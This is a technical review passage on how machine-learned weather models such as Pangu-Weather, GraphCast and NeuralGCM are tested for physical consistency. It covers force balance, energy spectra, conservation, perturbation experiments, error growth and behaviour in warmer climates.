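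Φ is the geopotential, g times the height of a constant-pressure surface. The vector k points upwards, Ω is the Earth's rotation rate and φ is latitude. The geostrophic wind blows along the contours of Φ and is fastest where they are close together.

The ageostrophic wind, the small difference between the actual wind and the geostrophic wind v_g, makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. A good forecast should therefore have as much ageostrophic wind as the real atmosphere, rather than none.

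The formula for the geostrophic wind, v_g, is very sensitive to noise because it divides the height gradient by the Coriolis parameter, which is small. A 1-metre error in the height difference between two points 56 kilometres apart (two ERA5 grid cells) changes v_g by 1.5 metres per second at 55 degrees latitude and by 7 metres per second at 10 degrees. If the points are only 5 kilometres apart, the change at 55 degrees is 16 metres per second.

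Hydrostatic balance is the vertical counterpart, in which the pressure difference across a layer of air supports the layer's weight. It ties the thickness of a layer to its temperature. Between the 850 and 500 hPa surfaces,

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R_d T_v ln(850/500),

where R_d is the gas constant of dry air and T_v the layer's mean temperature, corrected for moisture. Each extra degree adds 152 m²/s² to the difference, which makes the layer 15.5 metres thicker.

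Near the centre of a cyclone the air moves in tight circles, and the centrifugal force joins the other two horizontal forces. The three are in gradient-wind balance if

V²/r + fV = g ∂Z/∂r,

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it and Z the height of a pressure surface. Take a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre of a typhoon at 20 degrees latitude. The centrifugal term is then 0.05 m/s² and the Coriolis term only 0.0025. If an analyst applied the geostrophic formula to the same pressure field, it would give a wind of more than 1,000 metres per second.

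A mismatch with the geostrophic wind inside a typhoon is informative only when compared with a physics-based forecast of the same storm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) makes this comparison for Typhoon Khanun. Pangu-Weather captured the hydrostatic relation but had limited success with the geostrophic one, and it missed the storm's strong vertical winds.

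### The energy spectrum and what averaging does to it

A spectrum shows how much of the wind's energy belongs to large weather systems and how much to fine detail. The calculation splits the wind field into waves, with k waves around the globe, so that the wavelength is about 40,000 kilometres divided by k. The kinetic energy at each k is

E(k) = ½ Σ_m (|û_km|² + |v̂_km|²),

where û_km and v̂_km are the strengths of the waves in the two wind components and the sum runs over their orientations, m. For wavelengths between a few thousand and several hundred kilometres, the atmosphere's energy falls roughly as k⁻³. A wave a quarter as long then carries about 1/64 of the energy. A forecast can therefore lose nearly all its fine detail with little effect on its total energy or its average error.

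The ratio of the forecast's E(k) to the reference's shows the loss. One measure of effective resolution, the finest scale that the forecast represents properly, is the wavelength below which this ratio drops under one half. The effective resolution can be much coarser than the grid.

Blurring shows up in the spectrum but may not show up in the other checks. The geostrophic relation is linear, the hydrostatic relation is very nearly linear, and total mass is a sum. The average of many balanced states is therefore also balanced, and the average of many states with the right mass has the right mass. Kinetic energy is quadratic in wind speed, so averaging different winds reduces it. In the earlier example of a storm that brings winds of either 30 or 10 metres per second, the two outcomes have an average kinetic energy of 250 joules per kilogram, but the averaged wind of 20 metres per second has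 only 200.

A conditional mean can look better balanced than real weather because real states depart from balance differently, and averaging cancels part of these departures.

### Nine metrics for five models

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison to date in *PhysMetrics.Weather*. They scored 366 ten-day forecasts, one for each day of 2020, from HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi and NeuralGCM. They used ERA5 as the main reference. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes.

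Three of the nine metrics measure drift in dry air, water and energy. For water and energy, the researchers subtracted the trend in ERA5. Three more describe the wind spectrum at 500 hPa, about 5.5 kilometres up: the effective resolution, the spectral residual (the typical error in the logarithm of the energy at each scale), and the spectral divergence (the error in how the energy is distributed among scales).

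The last three metrics concern balance. For the geostrophic and hydrostatic relations, the researchers subtracted ERA5's typical mismatch from the forecast's, so a score of zero means the forecast is as imbalanced as ERA5. The ninth metric compares the distribution of lapse rates, the rates at which temperature falls with height. The table gives the results after ten days.

| Metric | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
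|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air drift, % per day | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | – |
| Water drift, % per day | −0.101 | −0.270 | +0.185 | +0.018 | – |
| Energy drift, % per day | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 | – |
| Effective resolution, km | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Spectral residual | 0.67 | 2.01 | 2.37 | 0.32 | 2.55 |
| Spectral divergence | 0.66 | 1.63 | 2.85 | 0.76 | 5.06 |
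| Excess geostrophic mismatch, m/s | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 | +28.79 |
| Excess hydrostatic mismatch, m²/s² | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |
| Lapse-rate distance | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.0052 | 0.0014 | 0.0081 |

GraphCast lost 0.031% of its dry air in ten days, equivalent to about 0.3 hPa of surface pressure. Pangu-Weather gained about 0.2 hPa, and HRES gained about 0.02 hPa. These drifts hardly matter in a ten-day forecast, where local pressure errors reach several hectopascals. They would matter in a long rollout, because at a constant rate GraphCast would lose all its dry air in less than 90 years.

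The atmosphere holds enough vapour to cover the Earth with about 25 millimetres of water. Relative to ERA5, GraphCast added almost half a millimetre in ten days and Pangu-Weather removed about 0.7 millimetres. The energy drifts are small percentages, but Pangu-Weather's energy loss converts to roughly 5 watts per square metre, compared with the 4 or so trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

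HRES is an imperfect benchmark here because it lost energy at about 3 watts per square metre, compared with 0.7 for GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues expected some loss, because weather services tune such models for accuracy over days rather than for closed budgets over years.

NeuralGCM's near-perfect score for conserving dry air mostly reflects ERA5 rather than the model, because the forecast archive lacked NeuralGCM's surface pressure and the researchers substituted ERA5's. The water and energy scores depend much less on this substitution. FuXi has no conservation scores because the archive lacked its humidity forecasts.

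The models differ more clearly in their spectra. GraphCast's effective resolution coarsened from 320 kilometres after 12 hours to 870 after five days and 1,127 after ten. Pangu-Weather's settled near 500 kilometres, while HRES and NeuralGCM stayed at the finest scale their grids allow. Training probably explains part of the difference between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast was trained on rollouts of up to three days, which rewards more averaging, while Pangu-Weather makes most of a long forecast in 24-hour steps, using a network trained to predict only one day ahead.

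However, the ranking depends on the cut-off. If a forecast has to keep 90% of the reference energy instead of half, NeuralGCM's effective resolution at ten days is about 2,500 kilometres and Pangu-Weather's is about 1,700.

FuXi lost energy at intermediate scales and had too much at the finest ones. Kasteleyn and colleagues think this excess may be artificial noise from grid point to grid point. FuXi's excess geostrophic mismatch grew from 4.9 metres per second after 12 hours to 28.8 after ten days. Noise would explain a figure that large, because the formula strongly amplifies small errors in height.

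All five models had a smaller hydrostatic mismatch than ERA5. The differences are slight. GraphCast's is equivalent to an error of 0.13 °C in the layer's temperature. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the learned models' low values to smoothing.

### A reference that leaks

Most of these scores measure how far a forecast departs from ERA5, which does not itself obey the laws of physics exactly. ERA5 is corrected with new observations every 12 hours, and each correction can add or remove mass, water and energy without a physical cause. Most users also work with a version interpolated to 37 pressure levels, or with only 13 of those levels. Calculating column totals from so few levels, some of which are below ground in mountainous areas, introduces further errors.

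A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also reproduce the errors in its water and energy budgets. A water or energy drift of zero relative to ERA5 therefore means that the forecast drifts as ERA5 does, and a model with perfectly closed budgets could get a worse score. The hydrostatic mismatch in ERA5 comes mainly from interpolation and from corrections towards observations, so a forecast with a smaller mismatch is not necessarily unphysical.

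Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated their tests with the HRES analysis as the reference instead of ERA5. This changed HRES's water drift at 12 hours from −0.204% to −0.061% per day, but at ten days the drift was −0.10% with either reference. HRES's spectral residual at ten days fell from 0.67 to 0.15, because ERA5 lacks fine detail that HRES correctly contains. On lapse rates, HRES had ranked behind Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM, but it ranked ahead of the learned models with the new reference.

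The short-range mass drifts are also uncertain because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast pressure at sea level, and converting it to pressure at the ground requires an assumed temperature profile. When the researchers applied the same conversion to HRES, its dry air drift over 12 hours rose from 0.0004% to 0.0144% per day. GraphCast's drift over 12 hours was 0.0091%, so the conversion alone could account for it. The effect disappeared when drift was measured over ten days.

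### When blurring passes for balance

Concern about physical consistency goes back to the first generation of learned models. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023; journal version 2024) compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and the IFS. It found that Pangu-Weather's effective resolution was 500 to 700 kilometres and that its ageostrophic wind was too weak relative to its geostrophic wind, increasingly so at longer lead times. A check that measured only closeness to geostrophic balance would therefore rate the forecasts as improving with lead time, even though they were losing the motions that produce weather.

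Over the ocean, the vertical motion implied by Pangu-Weather's winds was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts of the same nominal resolution. In forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS predicted 957 hPa, while the observed value was 944 hPa. The balance results cover only three days in September 2023, but the spectra cover six months.

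Bonavita also compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts with the mean of the IFS ensemble, which they should resemble if the blurring came only from averaging over uncertain outcomes. In the first 24 hours, the ensemble mean still had about as much fine-scale energy as ERA5, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it, so some of the blurring must have another cause.

Kasteleyn and colleagues found more geostrophic mismatch in Pangu-Weather than in ERA5, which seems to contradict Bonavita's result. The difference probably comes from how each study measured the mismatch. Bonavita compared average wind strengths poleward of 20 degrees. Kasteleyn and colleagues squared the mismatches, which gives more weight to isolated large values, and included latitudes down to 10 degrees, where noise has the largest effect.

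One forecast of a storm over the Netherlands was both blurred and noisy. Bris, a learned model from Norway's weather service, covers northern Europe on a 2.5-kilometre grid, about ten times finer than ERA5's. Its developers trained it on 43 years of ERA5 and then on 3.3 years of analyses from MEPS, a physics-based system with the same grid spacing. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, compared Bris with MEPS on storm Poly, which struck on 5 July 2023, after the training period.

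Bris did well on ordinary scores. It had lower wind errors than MEPS, and in a six-hour forecast it placed the storm's centre within 17 kilometres, compared with 14 for MEPS. Its strongest wind was 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.1 in MEPS and 26.4 in the analysis.

Pasquini and colleagues then checked geostrophic balance where it should hold, away from the sharply curving flow near the centre. Bris was much further from balance than MEPS or the analysis, and the gap widened with lead time. Bris's geopotential maps contained fine, erratic noise. Replacing each value with the average over the surrounding 13 by 13 grid points, a square 32.5 kilometres wide, removed most of the imbalance.

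Bris's winds had too much energy at wavelengths below 20 kilometres and too little between 30 and 300 kilometres. The smoothed forecast passes the check, but smoothing only removes the excess and doesn't restore the missing energy at the longer wavelengths.

The gradient-wind check is even easier to misread. Pasquini and colleagues applied it near the storm's centre by fitting a smooth surface to the geopotential, which also removed the noise. In a 30-hour forecast, Bris's winds south of the centre were at least 10 metres per second too weak, yet they mostly stayed within 5 metres per second of balance because Bris had weakened the pressure gradient too. MEPS and the analysis departed from balance by up to 15 metres per second, which is reasonable for a moving, fast-changing storm. Ranking the forecasts by closeness to balance would have put Bris ahead of MEPS, even though Bris missed the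 dangerous winds.

Pasquini and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the pattern of departures with the pattern in the analysis. They also checked continuity,

∂ω/∂p = −∇·v,

where ω is the vertical motion, measured as a rate of change of pressure, and ∇·v the rate at which the horizontal wind spreads out. Air that spreads out at one level has to be replaced from above or below. MEPS and the analysis showed this link clearly, while Bris showed it only in the broad structure of the storm. All of this comes from one storm and one version of Bris. The researchers suspect that the short period of high-resolution training contributed to the noise, and a newer version with a penalty on errors in the spectrum has better fine-scale structure.

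At large scales, learned models seem to acquire balance as part of the forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, October 2026) examines GraphCast, Aurora and a smaller model called ArchesWeather. Each model passes weather data through 16 to 48 processing blocks, and a decoder then turns the resulting internal numbers back into weather maps. The researchers trained a linear conversion for each block so that the decoder could also turn that block's unfinished output into maps. This let them follow the forecast as it developed from block to block in 48 cases from 2020.

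For features larger than about 1,000 kilometres, the ageostrophic wind was at most about a fifth as strong as the geostrophic wind from the earliest blocks onwards, except in ArchesWeather, where the ratio of the two started at 0.3. Smaller features started out less balanced, and their ratio fell by about 30% through the network. Beylich and colleagues conclude that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast and not a late correction. However, they trained each conversion to imitate the network's final internal state, which is already balanced. Since the geostrophic relation is linear, a linear conversion may produce some of the balance seen in the early blocks.

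The same study helps to interpret Bonavita's result. The finished forecasts were mostly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5, and those from ArchesWeather, which has a coarse grid, were much closer. When the researchers smoothed ERA5 to each model's effective resolution, most of the difference disappeared. At least in these models, excessive balance is largely another effect of blurring, so a fair check compares fields with the same amount of detail.

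### Consistent forecasts that are wrong

Physical consistency and accuracy are separate properties. If someone issued ten days of ERA5 from the same dates in another year as a forecast, its mass, spectrum and force balances would be as good as ERA5's, but it would be useless for predicting next week's weather.

In the withheld-cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues tested gradient-wind balance in the Category 5 storms that FourCastNet forecast with and without strong cyclones in its training data. In ERA5, the storms were balanced at every distance from the centre. In both versions' forecasts, balance broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, where the strongest winds implied by the pressure field were too far out. Given the spread among forecasts, the version that forecast intensity fairly well was no better balanced than the one that failed.

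The check would therefore not have shown which of the two forecasts of Hurricane Lee to trust. Sun and colleagues also doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough to fix the failure.

In newer ensembles, a storm's wind and pressure can be consistent with each other even when the storm is too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind and lowest pressure from each ensemble member's forecast of the 2025 cyclones. In WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, the winds were too weak and the pressures correspondingly too high. They then replaced the values with their ranks, which removes any steady bias in either quantity. The correlation between the wind and pressure ranks was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the HRES analysis.

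WeatherNext 2 learned this relation between wind and pressure even though its training score is computed separately for each variable and place. A rank correlation shows only that deeper storms have stronger winds, and the wind at a given pressure may still be wrong. But because these models get the relation roughly right, their errors in intensity may be easier to correct than errors in storm structure would be.

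Training on a probabilistic score reduces blurring but does not guarantee that a forecast has the right amount of energy. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that most models trained on squared error lose kinetic energy during a forecast, while FourCastNet 3, which is trained on a probabilistic score, gains it.

A model can also have a realistic energy spectrum and still behave unrealistically. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50-member ensembles for five days from 26 June 2021. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of AIFS all had about the right amount of energy at each scale. But in the atmosphere, energy also moves between scales, with a net flow from small features to larger ones.

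In the IFS ensemble, fine scales lost energy over the five days and the very largest gained it, as expected. The three learned models matched this for features larger than about 800 kilometres but not for smaller ones, and energy built up at fine scales in AIFS and GenCast. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM reproduced the energy transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales. Chen and colleagues used a single starting date and inferred the transfer from changes in the spectrum, which friction and other processes also affect. Still, checking a single forecast map can't detect this kind of fault, because it is in how one state leads to the next.

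## Perturbing the starting state to test the learned dynamics

A perturbation test examines how a model gets from one state to the next. The tester changes the starting state in a way that rarely or never occurs in real weather but whose outcome theory predicts, then checks whether the model responds as predicted. The training data contain no matching case, so the model can't get the response right by relying on a similar past day.

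### Four disturbances with known outcomes

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any single state in the training data. Left alone, the network would change this average map, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

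Here x is the state of the atmosphere, x̄ is the seasonal average, N is one step of Pangu-Weather, and f is an optional forcing added at every step. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x never changes, so any change must come from the disturbance.

In all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments, the disturbance spread outwards from where it began. They had expected the network to fail, because signals in the atmosphere travel at limited speeds but nothing in the training prevents a local disturbance from affecting the whole globe in one step.

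In one experiment, researchers warmed the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day. Winds along the equator converged on the heated region, and a rotating flow formed on either side of the equator, as theory predicts. By day 20, a chain of highs and lows extended into both hemispheres and was stronger in the northern one, where it was winter.

They also placed an isolated trough of low pressure east of Japan. Within two days a surface cyclone formed ahead of it, and by day four a train of disturbances had reached western North America. Small winter storms called polar lows developed behind the main cyclone. In summer conditions, the cyclones were much weaker and no polar lows appeared.

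Hakim and Masanam used a stranger starting state to test adjustment to balance. They lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres in one region and left the wind, the temperature and all other levels at their average values. This is strange because real troughs outside the tropics almost always have matching winds. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and turned to the right, and after six it was close to geostrophic balance. This timing is about right, since the Coriolis force at 40 degrees latitude turns freely moving air through a quarter circle in just under five hours.

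In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam added weak lows to the tropical Atlantic in average summer conditions. Lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while deeper ones quickly grew into hurricanes and followed the usual track to the northwest. When they repeated a strong case with all humidity removed, the storm decayed, which is correct because it had lost its source of energy.

These results are early evidence that a learned model can respond plausibly to unfamiliar states. But Hakim and Masanam compared them with textbook descriptions and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model. They also built the Pacific trough and the hurricane seeds from the patterns that usually accompany low pressure in ERA5, so these disturbances were closer to the network's training data than the unbalanced trough or the dry hurricane. A plausible hurricane can still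 be inaccurate. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's forecast of Hurricane Lee was too shallow, noisy and unrealistic in structure.

### How fast small errors should grow

Pangu-Weather failed a different test in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023), which examined how the model amplifies differences far smaller than the errors in today's starting states.

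Errors of today's size grow exponentially, and their squared size doubles in about a day. If all errors grew this way, a forecast would stay useful for

T = log₂(D*/D₀) days,

where D₀ is the squared error at the start and D* the level at which the forecast becomes useless. Halving the starting error would always add two days, and forecasts could in principle reach any distance ahead.

Physics-based models respond differently to a tiny starting error, which changes where individual clouds and showers form within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves and the outflow from storms spread these differences, which grow to the scale of weather systems and, after about two weeks, the whole planet. Smaller starting errors grow faster at first, so each improvement in the starting state extends the useful forecast by less. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead the weather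 can be predicted, however accurate the measurements are.

A simplified version of an argument by Edward Lorenz from 1969 shows where the limit comes from. Suppose an error needs about one turnover time, the time an eddy takes to rotate, to spread to eddies twice as large. The turnover time at wavenumber k is

τ(k) ∝ [k³E(k)]^(−1/2),

where E(k) is the energy spectrum. At wavelengths below about 400 kilometres, E(k) falls roughly as k^(−5/3), so τ shrinks by a factor of 0.63 each time the eddy size halves. The total time for an error to climb from ever smaller eddies is then τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …), which never exceeds 2.7τ. At longer wavelengths, where E(k) falls as k^(−3), τ is the same at every scale and the sum has no upper limit.

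Selz and Craig's follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), covers Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and a second version of FourCastNet. Each model produced five forecasts from 26 June 2021. The starting states differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis. The reference was ICON, Germany's physics-based model, on grids from 2.5 to 80 kilometres. Selz and Craig measured the spread among forecasts by the difference kinetic energy,

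DKE = var(u) + var(v),

which adds the variances of the two wind components across the five forecasts.

In ICON's 2.5-kilometre runs, DKE rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it grew slowly from the start or even shrank slightly. The other four models showed some rapid growth, but much of it was numerical noise. Graphics processors run these models at reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the disturbance being tested. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead, the rapid growth disappeared, and GraphCast's spread fell to about a fifth of its previous size. They could not run GenCast on ordinary processors.

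The location of the growth also showed that it was noise. ICON's differences grew mainly where rain was falling, but those in the learned models did not. Blurring alone can't explain why the learned models lacked the butterfly effect, because ICON still showed it on an 80-kilometre grid, where its forecasts were about as smooth as those of most of the learned models.

In longer runs, Selz and Craig reduced the starting error in steps from its present size to 0.1% of that. ICON's useful forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days, while the range of Pangu-Weather and Aurora grew with every reduction. Anyone using these two models to estimate how far better observations could extend forecasts would therefore find no limit.

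Slow error growth can also make an ensemble overconfident, because its members stay too close together. For now, the missing butterfly effect probably contributes little to this. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect dominates only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. After 48 hours, all the learned models had a realistic growth rate. In their 2023 test, Pangu-Weather also broadly agreed with physics-based runs when the starting errors were realistic. The missing effect may matter more for heavy thunderstorms over North America and for tropical cyclones turning into mid-latitude storms, where small errors may spread unusually fast.

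The 2026 comparison has two weaknesses. All of its runs, short and long, began on a single date, though they covered the whole globe. Its reference is also a simulation, because nobody can measure the real atmosphere accurately enough to watch such small errors grow.

### Ensemble models and the cause of the missing growth

Learned ensembles generate their own spread, so researchers can also test them the way forecasters use them. Chen and colleagues did this with the 50-member ensembles they used to study energy transfer. The spread in all four learned ensembles grew about as fast as in the IFS ensemble for features of about 4,000 kilometres and larger.

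Their results are less informative about the butterfly effect. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the IFS ensemble starts with as much spread as it can have. AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 started at a similar level, which left no room for rapid growth. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started much lower, by more than a factor of ten, and its fine-scale spread shrank during the first few hours when it should have grown. Selz and Craig tested GenCast more directly by keeping its internal random noise identical in every member and varying only the starting state.

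*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* traces the missing error growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The researchers used another system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, and trained networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but did not amplify tiny errors rapidly. When trained on every variable at the shortest interval, the networks amplified these errors much as the equations do, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

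All these networks were trained to minimize squared error, so training on squared error can't by itself suppress the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig had proposed that this training, combined with errors in the analyses, trains a network to give nearly the same forecast for slightly different starting states. But networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate model whose states contain no observation errors, also lacked the butterfly effect. The effect can therefore disappear without errors in the analyses, though such errors may contribute in models trained on ERA5.

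Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, which allowed a test on real weather. With only 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. With only 1-hour steps, it amplified tiny errors quickly, starting at the smallest scales, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up, and it produced more fine-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

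The same researchers also trained networks to predict the past from the present. Equations that include friction and mixing can't be run backwards for long, because the reversed processes quickly amplify small errors. Yet a network trained on ERA5 reconstructed earlier weather with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. The researchers conclude that the network had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that includes the average effect of small processes but not the rapid error growth they cause. On this view, the smoother system explains both why the forecasts are accurate and why the butterfly effect is missing.

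### An orbit model that did not recover Newton's law

It is hard to tell whether a weather model has learned the underlying law, because no short formula describes the whole atmosphere. Planetary motion is simpler. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

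Vafa and colleagues then disturbed the task instead of the starting state. A few examples of a new task leave many possible answers open, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these rather than others. If the network represents orbits by the quantities in Newton's mechanics, it should readily learn other simple functions of those quantities. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

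1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned, here the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose answers are a linear function of that state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset D, which gives 100 prediction functions m_D.
4. Apply all the copies to the same new orbits. For each pair of orbits x and x′, calculate how similar the predictions are: I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]².
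5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the network relies on the same state, the pairs that are similar for the oracle should be similar for the network too.

The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = G m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. The network predicted the force vectors for our solar system poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to five samples of its predictions and got a different formula each time.

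| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these laws omit the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from an oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover it.

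Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. This goes further than the evidence, because the samples were random subsets of one test set. If the network followed one simple law, it would follow that law in every subset. The variety of formulas suggests that no short formula fits the predictions well, but not necessarily that the network contains five separate laws.

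Another difficulty is that the network couldn't learn a planet's mass from its orbit, because the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues supplied two known forces for each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the motion. The formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

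Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's failure on how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the network's internal representation captured the bins' spatial arrangement only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

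They then trained transformers on a simpler problem, single planets around a star of fixed mass, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. What they could read from the network's internal values depended on how many past positions it could use. With two, they could read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly.

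The equation of motion suggests why two positions lead to the force. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where r is now the position vector and a the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The two known positions supply everything except a, so an accurate prediction requires the network to calculate it. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape.

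Transformers can therefore represent the force under suitable conditions. But even if a quantity can be read from a network, the network may not use it in a new task, and the inductive bias probe measures whether it does. Because the stellar mass was fixed, the experiment also can't show whether the network learned how force depends on mass.

### What a pass or a failure licenses

A correct response to one disturbance supports trust in the model for disturbances of similar kind and size. Pangu-Weather brought an unbalanced wind field close to balance within hours, yet it failed to amplify tiny errors properly. For a small disturbance x′, its response after one step is approximately

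x′(t+1) ≈ N′x′(t) + f,

where N′ describes how sensitive the network is to changes around the average state. A Pangu-Weather state contains about 72 million numbers, so there are about 72 million independent directions in which to disturb it, and each experiment tests only one. A correct response in that direction therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the law. Hakim and Masanam suggest a use that requires less trust, which is to screen many ideas quickly with a learned model and then check the promising ones with a physics-based model.

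A model that fails this test can still forecast reliably within its training range. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than those that calculated forces, because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. The ellipse-fitting networks' lack of a force law would matter if a second heavy body passed by, since the orbit would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces would do better in such unfamiliar situations.

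A failed test is a good reason not to use a model for a purpose that depends on the missing behaviour, such as estimating the limit of predictability with Pangu-Weather. But the set-up may have caused the failure, so a tester should first repeat the test on a different processor, at higher numerical precision or with the inputs in another format.

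## Running emulators in a warmer climate

A record-breaking event affects one place for a short time, but a warmer climate shifts the whole range of values. If a station's summer temperatures follow a normal distribution and their average rises by one standard deviation, temperatures that used to occur on only the hottest 2.3% of days occur on 16% of days. A temperature that only one day in six used to reach becomes the average.

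Climate simulations also run without correction from observations. A weather service restarts its model from new observations several times a day, so an error lasts no longer than one forecast. In a simulation of several decades, small errors can keep accumulating.

### Learned cloud schemes from 2018

Researchers ran into this problem before learned weather models became competitive. In 2018, two teams kept the equations of a climate model but replaced some of its parametrisations with learned ones. Both teams simulated an idealised, ocean-covered planet without seasons.

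In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest to imitate a conventional convection scheme, so they could check its output against the scheme's in any climate. A random forest is a set of decision trees that each output an average of similar training examples. In the climate it was trained on, the forest reproduced rainfall well (R² of 0.95), and average temperatures in long simulations were typically within 0.3 °C of the original model's.

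In a simulated climate 6.5 °C warmer, the random forest trained on the cooler climate had no skill at predicting convective heating within about 25 degrees of the equator, and the changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and much too large. The tropics in the warmer climate were hotter than anywhere in the training data, and their storm clouds reached higher.

Training on the warm climate and applying the forest to the cool one worked much better. The cool climate's tropics resemble higher latitudes in the warm climate, so the training data included similar columns of air. To confirm this, O'Gorman and Dwyer trained a forest only on the warm climate's latitudes beyond 25 degrees. It failed in the warm climate's tropics but did well in the cool climate's. This is translocation from one climate to another. Like translocation between regions, it depends on having similar conditions in the training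 data, and nowhere in the cool climate resembles the warm tropics.

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a neural network on a year of detailed cloud simulations, about 140 million examples. They then warmed the sea surface in steps of 1 °C, up to 4 °C. The network performed poorly in the much warmer climates. At 4 °C of warming, the heating from the main tropical rain band was indistinct and the temperature errors were large, especially in the stratosphere.

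A network trained only on the 4 °C warmer climate did well at the equator of the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. An emulator trained on a warmer climate is therefore not always reliable in a cooler one. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest also did poorly near the poles, but this mattered little because convection there is weak. Rasp and colleagues' network also calculated radiation, which matters at every latitude.

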